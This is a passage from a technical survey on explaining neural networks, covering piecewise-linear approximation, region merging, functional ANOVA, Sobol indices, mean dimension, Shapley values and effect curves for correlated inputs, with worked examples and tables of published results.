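At (1, 2), for example, the first minimum is 3 and the second is 0, so the output is 3. In *SPINE*, Grover, Tapase and colleagues (2021) fitted a smoothed version of this max-min form to the digit 0 score of a ReLU network trained on MNIST. With 1,024 linear functions, the test error was lowest, at 0.0151, when they arranged the functions in 16 groups of 64, and it was 0.0600 when each function had its own group. They don't report the variance of the score, so we can't convert these errors into an FVU.

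### Straight segments instead of smooth curves

A tanh or sigmoid network has no linear regions, but we can create them by replacing each activation function with straight segments. The method in *How to Explain Neural Networks* starts with the lines that the curve approaches at either end. It then finds the point where the gap to the curve is largest, adds the tangent there, and repeats. For tanh, the first three segments are −1, u and 1. They stay within 0.24 of the curve everywhere, including at u = 2, where the third-order Taylor polynomial has the wrong sign. Adding segments reduces the approximation error of each activation function, and therefore of the whole network, towards zero.

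The paper's experiments are early and small. The first used toy networks with two inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 5 units, and two outputs. The paper compares plots of the decision boundaries before and after replacing the sigmoid or tanh with three segments, and calls the method successful without measuring the difference. The second used networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and ten outputs, trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. The table shows their accuracy in per cent. ELU is another variant of ReLU with a curve in place of the flat part.

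| Version of the network | Sigmoid | tanh | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.44 | 81.48 | 91.38 |
| 2 segments | 86.73 | 80.44 | 90.93 |
| 3 segments | 88.13 | 81.48 | 90.95 |
| 5 segments | 88.51 | 81.59 | 90.91 |

With three or more segments, the accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the original. But accuracy is measured against the true labels, so two classifiers with equal accuracy can still disagree on many images. Accuracy is also a poor check on the slopes. With two segments, the sigmoid and tanh are replaced by the flat lines at either end, so these networks are constant within each region and all their local slopes are zero, yet they lost less than two points of accuracy.

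The published version (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability as Approximation*) contains the same table. It also describes a fully connected ReLU network trained to imitate LeNet, a small convolutional network. The trained network predicted the same class as LeNet on 92.82% of the FashionMNIST test images. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that extracting every linear piece becomes infeasible when there are many inputs, and that they cannot control the error of the imitation.

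### Explaining one decision

For a single decision, we need only the formula for one region, which is exact and takes little more computation than running the network. Chu and colleagues tested this on two pairs of FashionMNIST classes, ankle boots against bags and coats against pullovers, using networks with hidden layers of 8 and 2 units. On 600 test images per pair, the local formulas matched the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's approximations did not and sometimes gave probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1.

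For about half of the images, the most similar other image received an identical explanation because it was in the same region. Otherwise the slopes can differ sharply, however similar the images are. When an input crosses a boundary where one unit switches on, w changes by

(slope of the output in the unit's activity) × (slopes of the unit's potential in the inputs)

and this product does not depend on the distance between the inputs on either side. Crossing from the right wedge to the top one in the example changes the slopes from (0, 2) to (1, 1). The output doesn't jump, because the unit's potential is zero at the boundary.

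An explanation of one decision should therefore include how far the input can move before the formula stops applying. At (2, 1), the second unit of the example has a potential of 1 and its weight vector has length √2, so the nearest boundary is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away. Chu and colleagues also examine the coefficients of the boundaries to see which inputs place an image in its region.

### Describing the whole function

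To summarise the network, we would have to list the formula for every region. Chu and colleagues counted 78 regions for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers, out of 1,024 conceivable patterns of ten hidden units. Lists of this length are manageable, but the networks were tiny. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the regions that contained training data in larger networks, which had two hidden layers of 20 units for Boston Housing and four of 40 units for the other data sets.

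| Data set | Training cases | Regions | Regions with a single case or class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with changing frequency | 1,600 | 64 | not reported |
| Two noisy circles | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston Housing | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Credit applications | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

On the credit data, nearly every applicant has a separate formula. Writing down 35 slopes and an intercept for each region takes 267,228 numbers, while the network has 6,401 weights and biases. The exact description is about 40 times as long as the network and still leaves out any region that only future applicants will fall into. The number of regions also tends to grow with the network's depth.

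The formulas describe the network exactly, but Sudjianto and colleagues question how reliably those for very small regions describe the world, since one applicant's outcome cannot determine 35 slopes.

A function with many regions isn't always complicated. On the credit data, at least nine of the ten largest regions had formulas that also worked well on the whole training set. Gamba and colleagues (2022), cited in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026), similarly showed that many regions of trained networks have nearly the same linear function. This suggests that we can merge many regions without changing the function much.

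### Merging regions

Sudjianto and colleagues' merging method joins regions that are close together and have similar slopes and intercepts. It then absorbs any group with too few training cases (30, for example) into a nearby larger one, and fits a new linear or logistic regression to each group. The table shows the average test results over 100 repetitions. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A higher AUC and a lower mean squared error (MSE) are better.

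| Data set | Measure | Original network | After merging | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | MSE | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
| Circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston Housing | MSE | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| Credit applications | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

Merging hurt performance the most on the two artificial data sets, where the true relationship is strongly curved. On the credit data, one or two logistic regressions did slightly better than a network with thousands of regions.

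In a case study of mortgage defaults, merging reduced 62 pieces to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest piece contained 85% of the loans, and the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value mattered most there. In a smaller piece, where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. The three pieces are a useful summary, but assigning a new loan to one of them still requires the original network.

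The merged models predict well, but these results don't show that the models describe the network. Sudjianto and colleagues fit the new regressions to the true outcomes and also test them on true outcomes. A merged model that predicts better than the network must give different outputs from the network's. To explain the network, we should fit the regressions to its outputs and report the FVU.

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) first train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep one. They then group inputs that turn on similar sets of hidden units and fit a linear model to each group. The final prediction is a weighted average of these models, which smooths the transitions between groups, though one model usually dominates the average. The root mean squared error (RMSE) and AUC in the table are averages over five runs.

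| Data set | Measure | Deep network | Shallow imitation | Merged pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | RMSE | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 |
| California house values | RMSE | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 |
| Forest types (Covertype) | AUC | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 |

The shallow imitation lost almost no accuracy, so merging caused nearly all of the added error. Merging raised the error by more than half for bicycle rentals and by about a sixth for house values. These figures also measure accuracy on true outcomes, so the disagreement with the deep network may be larger or smaller.

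Using more pieces doesn't always reduce the error, because each piece has less data. For bicycle rentals, the error was lowest with 10 pieces and rose after that. For house values, the error kept falling up to 200 pieces, and Cheng and colleagues settled on 150, which gives 1,350 coefficients with eight inputs. They also trained a linear classifier to explain which piece each case belongs to, but its AUC was only 0.738 on the house values, compared with 0.988 on the bicycle rentals.

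The Covertype result also helps explain why the network that NN2Poly converted, which was trained on the same data, was almost linear, a question that paper left open. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.937, well below the deep network's 0.995. Since an ordinary network can learn much from this data that a linear model misses, the NN2Poly network was probably almost linear because of how it was trained.

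Other methods decide what to merge in different ways. The regions in *ORCAID* (2026) come from a decision tree that imitates a reinforcement-learning policy. For each pair of neighbouring regions, the method fits one regression to both and compares its error with the errors of the separate fits. This directly tests how a merger would affect the error, whereas similar slopes are only an indirect sign. Plate and colleagues simplify the network itself, to speed up optimisation rather than to explain it. They remove units that are almost always off, merge units that switch on together, and make units linear if they are almost always on. In a chemical engineering problem with three such networks, computing time fell by 40 to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference.

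For the example network, we can calculate the cost of merging exactly. Joining the right wedge to the top one and the left wedge to the bottom one leaves two pieces, with the best fits

0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.564, where x1 + x2 is positive

−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.564, where it is negative

Their slopes are the averages of those in the merged wedges, and the FVU is 0.133. Merging everything into the single line x2 doubles the FVU to 0.267. The quadratic x2 + 0.564·x1·x2 has an FVU of 0.033 and needs fewer coefficients than the two lines. A function with a product of inputs therefore describes this network better than two linear pieces do, even though the network is itself piecewise linear.

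## Measuring which inputs and interactions drive the output

The squared local slopes gave x1 a quarter of the importance in the example network, but they could not show that x1 acts only jointly with x2. Functional ANOVA can show this because it splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each input and an interaction for each combination of inputs, then gives each effect and interaction a share of the output's variance. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace the method to Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969. The standard version assumes independent inputs, and the next section covers correlated ones.

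### Splitting the output into parts

For two inputs, the decomposition has the form

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Many choices of parts satisfy this equation. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example

x1 + x2 + x1·x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1·(x2 + 2)

Both sides are the same function, but the main effect of x1 has a slope of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, where the interaction includes part of x1's effect. Märtens and Yau (2020) point out in *Neural Decomposition* that this can always happen when each part is a separate network, because the network for the pair can approximate any function of x1 when its weights on x2 are zero.

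Functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity by computing the parts in order of size. For each set of inputs, we average the output over all the other inputs and subtract the parts we already have:

f0 = E[f]

f1(x1) = E[f | x1] − f0

f12(x1, x2) = E[f | x1, x2] − f1(x1) − f2(x2) − f0

Here E[f | x1] is the average output when x1 is fixed. For a set S of any size, the rule is

fS(xS) = E[f | xS] − Σ fT(xT)

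where the sum runs over all smaller sets T contained in S, including the empty set, whose part is f0.

As a result, every part except the constant averages to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever the values of the others. For example, averaging f12 over x2 gives E[f | x1] − f1(x1) − 0 − f0, which is zero by the definition of f1. If x1 and x2 have mean zero, the left-hand version of the example above meets this condition, but the right-hand version does not because x1·(x2 + 2) averages to 2·x1 over x2.

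Only one set of parts can add up to f and have these zero averages. Averaging their sum over every input leaves only the constant, so the constant must equal E[f]. Averaging over every input except x1 leaves only the constant and f1, which determines f1. The same argument then determines the other main effects, the pairs and so on.

The zero averages also make the variance of f equal to the sum of the parts' variances. For any two different parts, at least one input appears in one but not the other. Averaging their product over that input first gives zero, so the parts are uncorrelated. This step requires independent inputs, because otherwise we could not average over one input without changing the distribution of the others.

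The example network computes f = x2 + sign(x1·x2)·min(|x1|, |x2|). With standard normal inputs, the joint term averages to zero over either input, so f0 = 0, f1 = 0, f2 = x2 and f12 is the joint term. The rewritten form from the first section was therefore already the functional ANOVA decomposition.

### Sobol indices and mean dimension

Sobol indices are the variances of the parts divided by the variance of the output. In the example, x2 alone accounts for 73.3% of the variance, the interaction between x1 and x2 for 26.7%, and x1 alone for none. An input's first-order index is the share from its main effect, and its total index also includes the share from every interaction that involves it.

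| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.267 |
| x2 | 0.733 | 1 |

Both indices can be expressed as approximation errors. One minus an input's first-order index is the FVU of the best approximant that uses only that input. Its total index is the FVU of the best approximant that uses all the other inputs. The best approximant without x1 is x2, with an FVU of 0.267, and the best without x2 is the constant 0, with an FVU of 1.

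Ranking inputs by main effects would lead us to discard x1, and so would ranking them by average slope, since the average slope in x1 is also zero. If we then used x2 alone, we would predict an output of 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where the network returns 2 and 0. The total index is a better guide to which inputs we can drop, because it is zero only if the output does not depend on the input at all (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022, *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*). If an input's total index is above its first-order index, the input takes part in interactions, but the indices don't show which ones (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025).

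The mean dimension summarises the decomposition as the average number of inputs in a part, weighted by each part's share of the variance. For the example, this is 1·0.733 + 2·0.267 = 1.267. It also equals the sum of the total indices, because a part with k inputs is counted in k of those indices. The mean dimension is 1 for a function without interactions and p for a function that consists of a single interaction among p inputs.

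Mean dimension differs from polynomial degree. For example, the function sin(20·x1) + sin(20·x2) has a mean dimension of 1, but only a high-degree polynomial can approximate it closely. Like the FVU, the mean dimension depends on the input distribution. For the example network, it rises to 1.333 if the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and to 1.5 if they are 1 or −1 with equal probability.

### Computing the indices from a polynomial

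Once we have an orthogonal polynomial approximant, computing the indices takes little extra computation. Each term cφ explains a variance of c²·E[φ²], and we find the variance of a part by adding these up over all terms that contain exactly its inputs. For example, with Hermite polynomials, x1 and x1² − 1 count towards the main effect of x1, while x1·x2 and (x1² − 1)·x2 count towards the interaction between x1 and x2. Engineers call these expansions polynomial chaos, and *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) applies this calculation to image classifiers.

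For the example network, the two terms of the best quadratic, x2 + 0.564·x1·x2, give shares of 0.733 and 0.233. The remaining 0.033 is the FVU, which here belongs entirely to the pair. In general, if the coefficients are exact, each index is too low by at most the FVU, because the missing variance can only add to the parts. An FVU of 0.05 hardly matters for an input with an index of 0.6, but an input with an index of 0.01 could have most of its influence in the missing variance. Dividing by the polynomial's variance instead of the network's would give 0.759 and 0.241, which add up to 1 and so don't show that any variance is missing.

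The coefficients of ordinary monomials are not a substitute for these indices. They change with the units of the inputs, whereas c²·E[φ²] does not. Overlap between monomials is harder to notice. Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent, each with mean 10 and variance 1, and that the output is x1·x2. The polynomial has a single term, which looks like a pure interaction, but

x1·x2 = 100 + 10·(x1 − 10) + 10·(x2 − 10) + (x1 − 10)·(x2 − 10)

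so the main effects account for 200/201 of the variance, or 99.5%. Conversely, (x1 − 10)·(x2 − 10) is a pure interaction, but multiplying it out gives x1 and x2 coefficients of −10 and their product a coefficient of only 1. Scaling inputs to lie between −1 and 1, as Morala and colleagues do, solves the problem of units but not that of overlap, since the scaled inputs can still have averages far from zero.

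### Shapley values

Many users want one score per input for a particular prediction. The most popular method is SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each input's changes over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

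At (1, 1), the example network's output is 2, and its average output is 0. If we reveal x1 first, the expected output stays at 0, and revealing x2 then raises it to 2. If we reveal x2 first, the expected output rises to 1, and x1 adds the other 1. Averaged over the two orders, x1 contributes 0.5 and x2 contributes 1.5.

For independent inputs, the ANOVA parts give the same answer more directly. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that SHAP divides each part equally among its inputs, so the Shapley value of input j is

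Σ fS(xS)/|S|

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. At (1, 1) the parts are 1 for x2 and 1 for the pair. Each input receives half of the pair's contribution, and x2 keeps its own.

| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Part for x2 | Part for the pair | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
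| (1, −1) | −2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A single score per input doesn't show whether the inputs act alone or together. At (1, 1), the function 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 has the same output and Shapley values as the network, but its inputs don't interact. Changing x1 to −1 lowers this function's output from 2 to 1, but lowers the network's to 0. We can predict which drop will occur from the ANOVA parts, because the pair's part changes sign with x1, but not from the Shapley values at (1, 1).

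One argument for Shapley values is that, as Shapley proved, only one rule satisfies all four of the axioms behind them. The scores must add up to the total, an input with no effect must get zero, inputs that play the same role must get equal scores, and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of the separate scores. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) applies the rule to variances instead of individual predictions. In the example, this gives x1 a share of 0.133 and x2 a share of 0.867, each between the input's first-order and total indices. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, even when the inputs are correlated. First-order indices add up to less than 1 and total indices to more than 1 whenever there are interactions. Single scores are also more practical, since people can take in an image with one score for each of 784 pixels but not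 a list of 306,936 pairs.

The axioms determine how to divide a joint effect among the inputs, but not whether to divide it. A better defense of Shapley values is that they do reveal interactions when we look across many predictions. If we fix one input and average its Shapley value over the others, the interactions cancel and only the main effect remains. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) shows this for a fully connected network trained on census data, where the estimated main effect of age runs through the middle of the SHAP values. The scatter around the main effect comes from interactions. In the example, the Shapley values of x1 scatter around zero by up to |x1|/2. A plot of them would show that x1 matters, but not that it interacts with x2.

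### Estimating total indices by sampling

We can also estimate total indices without an approximant, using only queries to the network:

1. Draw an input at random and record the output.
2. Redraw input j from its distribution, leave the other inputs unchanged, and record the new output.
3. Repeat many times, average the squared differences between the two outputs, and halve the result.
4. Divide by the variance of the output.

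This works because the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is twice its variance. Step 3 therefore gives the variance that remains when we know every input except j. If the inputs in the example are 1 or −1 with equal probability, redrawing x1 changes its value half the time, and the output then changes by 2. The average squared difference is therefore 2, and dividing half of that by the output's variance, which is 2, gives a total index of 0.5. To estimate first-order indices, we keep input j and redraw all the others.

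With N pairs for each of p inputs, this takes 2Np runs of the network. For 784 pixels and 100,000 pairs per pixel, that is about 157 million runs. Hoyt and Owen compare two methods that need about half as many. The radial method compares each of N starting points with p others that each differ from it in one input, which takes N(p + 1) runs. The winding stairs method changes the inputs one after another without restoring their earlier values. It uses most outputs in two comparisons, so it takes Np + 1 runs.

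Reusing outputs can make the estimate of the mean dimension less precise, because an unusual output at a shared starting point affects all p total indices. In Hoyt and Owen's tests on a digit classifier, the radial method always had a higher variance than independent pairs. For the class scores, the variance was less than twice as high, so the method was still worthwhile because it needed half the computation. A version of winding stairs that starts afresh after each pass through the pixels was more precise than the radial method in every comparison. For ranking inputs, however, shared errors are an advantage because they partly cancel when we subtract one total index from another.

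### Mean dimensions of trained networks

The digit classifier was a convolutional network with 98.5% accuracy on MNIST. More than 10²³⁶ sets of pixels could interact, but the mean dimension can be computed from 784 total indices, one per pixel. Hoyt and Owen estimated it for all ten class scores under 13 input distributions, such as random black and white pixels, or pixels drawn separately from images of a single digit. For the scores before softmax, the mean dimension ranged from 1.35 to 1.92. Even at 1.92, main effects and pairs must account for at least 54% of the variance, and interactions among 100 or more pixels for less than 1%.

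After softmax, most estimates of the mean dimension were between about 3 and 20, consistent with the earlier observation that softmax creates interactions absent from the scores. Two estimates, 936 and 4,109, are impossible because the mean dimension cannot exceed 784. Both are for the probability of the digit 1, which hardly varied under those distributions, so the calculation divided by a tiny variance.

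The low values before softmax suggest that functions of one or two inputs might describe a network well. But the agreement across 13 distributions is weaker evidence than it seems. In all 13, the pixels are independent and the images don't look like real digits, so the results could all be misleading in the same way about how the network handles real digits.

Hahn and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by replacing an input's value with its value in another randomly chosen case from the data set. They tested this on the Ishigami function,

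sin(x1) + 7·sin²(x2) + 0.1·x3⁴·sin(x1)

with inputs uniform between −π and π. Like x1 in the example network, x3 has no main effect here but acts through an interaction. The function's mean dimension is 1.24, and fully connected ReLU networks trained on it averaged 1.241.

They also trained a fully connected network to imitate a 12-input simulator of leaks from a nuclear waste site. Two inputs, stream flow rate and groundwater velocity, had total indices of 0.66 and 0.63. These add up to more than 1, so interactions must be important. The mean dimension was about 2 and rose early in training before levelling off.

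To find out where interactions arise, Hahn and colleagues treated every hidden unit as an output and estimated its mean dimension. The mean dimension rose after each activation function but not after the weighted sums. In untrained networks with 200 normally distributed inputs and random weights, the mean dimension of the output averaged 1.86 with ReLU and only 1.05 with tanh. This is probably because tanh is almost linear near zero, whereas ReLU bends there. Weighted sums can even remove interactions. For any weighted sum u of the inputs, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) both contain interactions, but their difference is u, which has none.

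Larger networks tended to have higher mean dimensions. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimate was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and 5.55 and 7.91 for the much deeper DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101. For ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, the estimates were 6.14, 6.29, 7.65, 8.06 and 7.80, with little change beyond 50 layers.

We can't compare these figures directly with Hoyt and Owen's. The output was the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which includes the effect of softmax. The inputs were principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels, rather than individual pixels. Uncorrelated inputs can still depend on each other, and several of the estimates for LeNet-5's inner layers were below 1, the lowest at 0.79. A true mean dimension is never below 1, so the estimates for photographs are better suited to comparing networks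 than to counting how many inputs interact.

Training also affects the mean dimension. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues measured it on random inputs of 1 and −1, regardless of the training data. They trained tanh networks with one hidden layer on 20,000 MNIST images, 20% of which had random labels. As they widened the hidden layer, the mean dimension and the test error both peaked at about the width at which the network could just fit every training label. Near that width, it also took fewer random pixel changes to alter a correct prediction.

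Demyanenko and colleagues could raise or lower the mean dimension deliberately. In networks with fixed random hidden weights, a stronger penalty on large output weights flattened the peak in mean dimension. When they trained ordinary networks on random labels before the correct ones, longer training on random labels led to a higher mean dimension and a higher test error. They suggest using the mean dimension to detect overfitting without any data. However, a lower mean dimension does not always mean better generalisation. In their analysis of networks with random hidden weights learning a linear rule, which has a mean dimension of 1, the networks that generalised best usually had a mean dimension above 1, and forcing it down with a very strong penalty made them generalise worse.

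*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that many networks emphasise both low-order and high-order interactions and neglect those in between. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that low-order interactions dominate, because the paper measures the interaction between two inputs at a time and defines order as the number of other inputs left in place during the measurement. By this definition, the product x1·x2 is equally strong at every order, so a high value at high orders need not mean that many inputs interact.

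### Computing the parts analytically

Total indices measure how much an input matters, but not the shape of its effect. To plot a main effect, we need the average output at each value of the input, and each average is an integral over all the other inputs. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024) report in *Neural-ANOVA* that approximating such an integral numerically can take at least 10,000 evaluations in five dimensions. Their method needs 32, but the network has to be trained in a special way.

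Instead of fitting a network G to the data, they fit its mixed partial derivative, taken once with respect to each input. For two inputs between 0 and 1, this means that

f(x1, x2) ≈ ∂²G/∂x1∂x2

Since integration reverses differentiation, the average of the fitted function follows from the values of G at the corners:

f0 = G(1, 1) − G(0, 1) − G(1, 0) + G(0, 0)

To get the main effect of x1, we integrate over x2 only:

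f1(x1) = ∂G/∂x1(x1, 1) − ∂G/∂x1(x1, 0) − f0

With K inputs, the average requires 2^K evaluations, one per corner. The results are exact for the fitted function when the inputs are uniformly distributed. On the Ishigami function, Neural-ANOVA gave shares of the output variance of 0.305 for x1, 0.439 for x2 and 0.256 for the pair x1 and x3. The true values are 0.314, 0.442 and 0.244.

Training is slower because it computes high-order derivatives. On a simulated piston with seven inputs, it took 858 seconds, compared with 121 for an ordinary network. Limmer and colleagues recommend the current implementation for up to about ten inputs. The method also can't use ReLU, because the mixed derivative of a ReLU network is zero within each linear region. The table shows the root mean squared errors on test data.

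| Data | Ordinary network | Neural-ANOVA, all parts | Main effects and pairs | Main effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated piston | 0.00005 | 0.00017 | 0.0162 | 0.0394 |
| Power plant output | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.167 |
| Concrete strength | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.151 |

For the piston, using only main effects and pairwise interactions gives an error about 100 times that of the full decomposition, so interactions among three or more inputs matter. The power plant's output is almost additive. For concrete strength, an additive network had an error of only 0.071, although adding pairwise interactions to the decomposition seems to help a lot. The parts Neural-ANOVA finds for concrete probably reflect its poor fit to a small data set more than how concrete behaves.

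A network trained in this way is also not the one we set out to explain. We could train it on the original network's outputs, which would supply unlimited data, and then check the FVU. The same applies to networks with the zero averages built in, like the one Park, Kong and colleagues propose. On three artificial data sets, they scored how well the estimated importance of each part separated real effects from absent ones, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Their network scored between 0.94 and 1, while additive networks without the constraint scored between 0.31 and 0.52.

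Such networks need a separate component for every main effect and interaction they include. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says that users therefore rarely include interactions among more than two inputs. Its version adds one input at a time to existing components, so it can find larger interactions without listing them all. *SCAN* (2026) argues that this kind of search still struggles to explore the possible components adequately, because their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

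## Separating the effects of correlated inputs

Real inputs are rarely independent. Taller people usually weigh more, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Functional ANOVA, as described so far, requires independent inputs.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* uses a linear function to show how the decomposition breaks down when inputs are correlated. Suppose that x1 and x2 are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and that f = β1·x1 + β2·x2. Knowing x1 now tells us something about x2, whose expected value is ρ·x1. The formulas from the previous section then give

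f1 = (β1 + β2·ρ)·x1

f2 = (β2 + β1·ρ)·x2

f12 = −β2·ρ·x1 − β1·ρ·x2

so a function that merely adds its inputs appears to have an interaction. If both βs are 1 and ρ is 0.5, the parts have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75. These add up to 5.25, but the variance of the output is only 3.

In the extreme case, x1 = x2 and the example network computes ReLU(2·x2) − ReLU(0) = 2·ReLU(x2). We could equally write this as 2·ReLU(x1), ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) or x2 + |x1|, so no amount of such data can show which input drives the output. We can still query the network where x1 and x2 differ, but training does not constrain its output there. A network that computes 2·ReLU(x2) everywhere, without using x1, would fit the same data equally well.

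The table shows the curves that five methods give for the example network when x1 = x2, leaving out constants.

| Method | What it does | Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Averages over the other input as if it were independent | 0 | x2 |
| Conditional average | Averages over the values of the other input that occur together with this one | 2·ReLU(x1) | 2·ReLU(x2) |
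| Accumulated local effects | Adds up the average effects of small changes | ½·\|x1\| | x2 + ½·\|x2\| |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | Fits the curves for both inputs together | not unique | not unique |
| NObSP | Removes what the other input could explain, then fits a curve | 0 | 0 |

### Partial dependence and conditional averages

To compute the partial dependence on x1, we set x1 to the same value in every row of the data, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the network's outputs. Repeating this for a range of x1 values gives a curve. The calculation uses only the separate distributions of the inputs, so for the example network the curve for x1 is 0 and the curve for x2 is x2, the same as for independent inputs.

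The drawback is that we have to run the network on combinations of inputs that never occur. To find the curve at x1 = 2, we query points such as (2, −2), although the two inputs are always equal in the data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered closely around the line x1 = x2. Most of the queries for a single point on the curve are far from any data. A simple model of the correct form might still be reliable there, but we can't expect this of a flexible one. For the network that ignores x1, the curve for x2 would be 2·ReLU(x2) instead of x2, although the two networks agree on every input they will ever receive.

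Park and colleagues use the same convention in their networks with built-in zero averages. Averaging over each input's separate distribution makes the decomposition unique even for correlated data, but the averages are then zero only for hypothetical inputs drawn independently. In the example, the interaction term equals |x2| whenever x1 = x2. On the actual data, it averages 0.8 and looks like the effect of a single input.

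Conditional averages avoid unrealistic inputs. The curve for x1 is E[f | x1], the average output over cases that have that value of x1. In the example, this credits each input with the entire output, so adding the curves counts the output twice. Inputs that the network ignores can also receive credit. If a medical network uses weight but not height, the curve for height will still slope, because taller people weigh more. Apley and Zhu compare this to omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant input. The curve is correct as a prediction from height alone, but it doesn't show what the network does with height.

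### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's alternative, accumulated local effects or ALE, averages changes in the output instead of the output itself:

1. Divide the range of the input into short intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, move the input to the upper end and then to the lower end, leaving the other inputs unchanged, and record the difference between the two outputs.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
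4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

For a smooth function and very short intervals, the curve for x1 is

∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz

with the integral running from the smallest value of x1 up to the value of interest. The queries stay close to real cases because each input moves only within its interval. Taking differences also cancels the direct contribution of the other inputs, so height gets no credit for weight. If the function is a sum of single-input functions, ALE recovers each of them up to a constant, as does partial dependence. ALE is also cheaper. With 1,000 cases it takes 2,000 queries per input, whereas partial dependence at 100 values takes 100,000.

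In the example, every point with x1 = x2 lies on the crease where the second unit switches on. At (1, 1), raising x1 slightly leaves the output unchanged, and lowering it reduces the output at a rate of 1, so the average slope is ½. At (−1, −1) the average slope is −½. Adding up these slopes gives ½·|x1|, and the same steps for x2 give x2 + ½·|x2|. The two curves add up to the network's output on the data. For standard normal inputs, the curves have variances of 0.091 and 1.091, which add up to less than the output's variance of 1.363 because the curves have a positive covariance.

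However, ALE doesn't remove the ambiguity. Even a tiny change to x1 with x2 held fixed moves the input off the line x1 = x2. For the network that ignores x1, ALE would give x1 a flat curve. How ALE divides the effect between x1 and x2 therefore depends on how the network behaves just beside the data, where training barely constrains it.

### Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA

In 2007, Giles Hooker generalised functional ANOVA to correlated inputs by relaxing one of its conditions. The two main effects may be correlated with each other, but the interaction between x1 and x2 must still be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone or x2 alone. This property is called hierarchical orthogonality. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) describes how Hooker found the parts by minimising the mean squared error under this constraint. With two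 inputs, this means fitting f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) by least squares and treating the remainder as the interaction. For the linear function above, the main effects are β1·x1 and β2·x2, and the interaction is zero.

What counts as an interaction now depends on the correlation. For independent standard normal inputs, x1·x2 is a pure interaction. With correlation ρ, it has the main effects

ρ/(1 + ρ²)·(x1² − 1) and ρ/(1 + ρ²)·(x2² − 1)

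and the interaction accounts for a share of ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))² of the variance. This is 36% at ρ = 0.5 and only 1.1% at ρ = 0.9, because the product of two nearly equal numbers is almost a square. A small interaction therefore doesn't mean that the network treats the inputs separately. It means that single-input curves can imitate the network on these data.

*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) points out that we can no longer compute the parts one after another, starting with the smallest sets of inputs. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe the available methods as cumbersome and computationally demanding, partly because they require specialised approximations of the model. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* makes the calculation more direct by constructing an explicit basis for each part, so only the coefficients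 need to be estimated.

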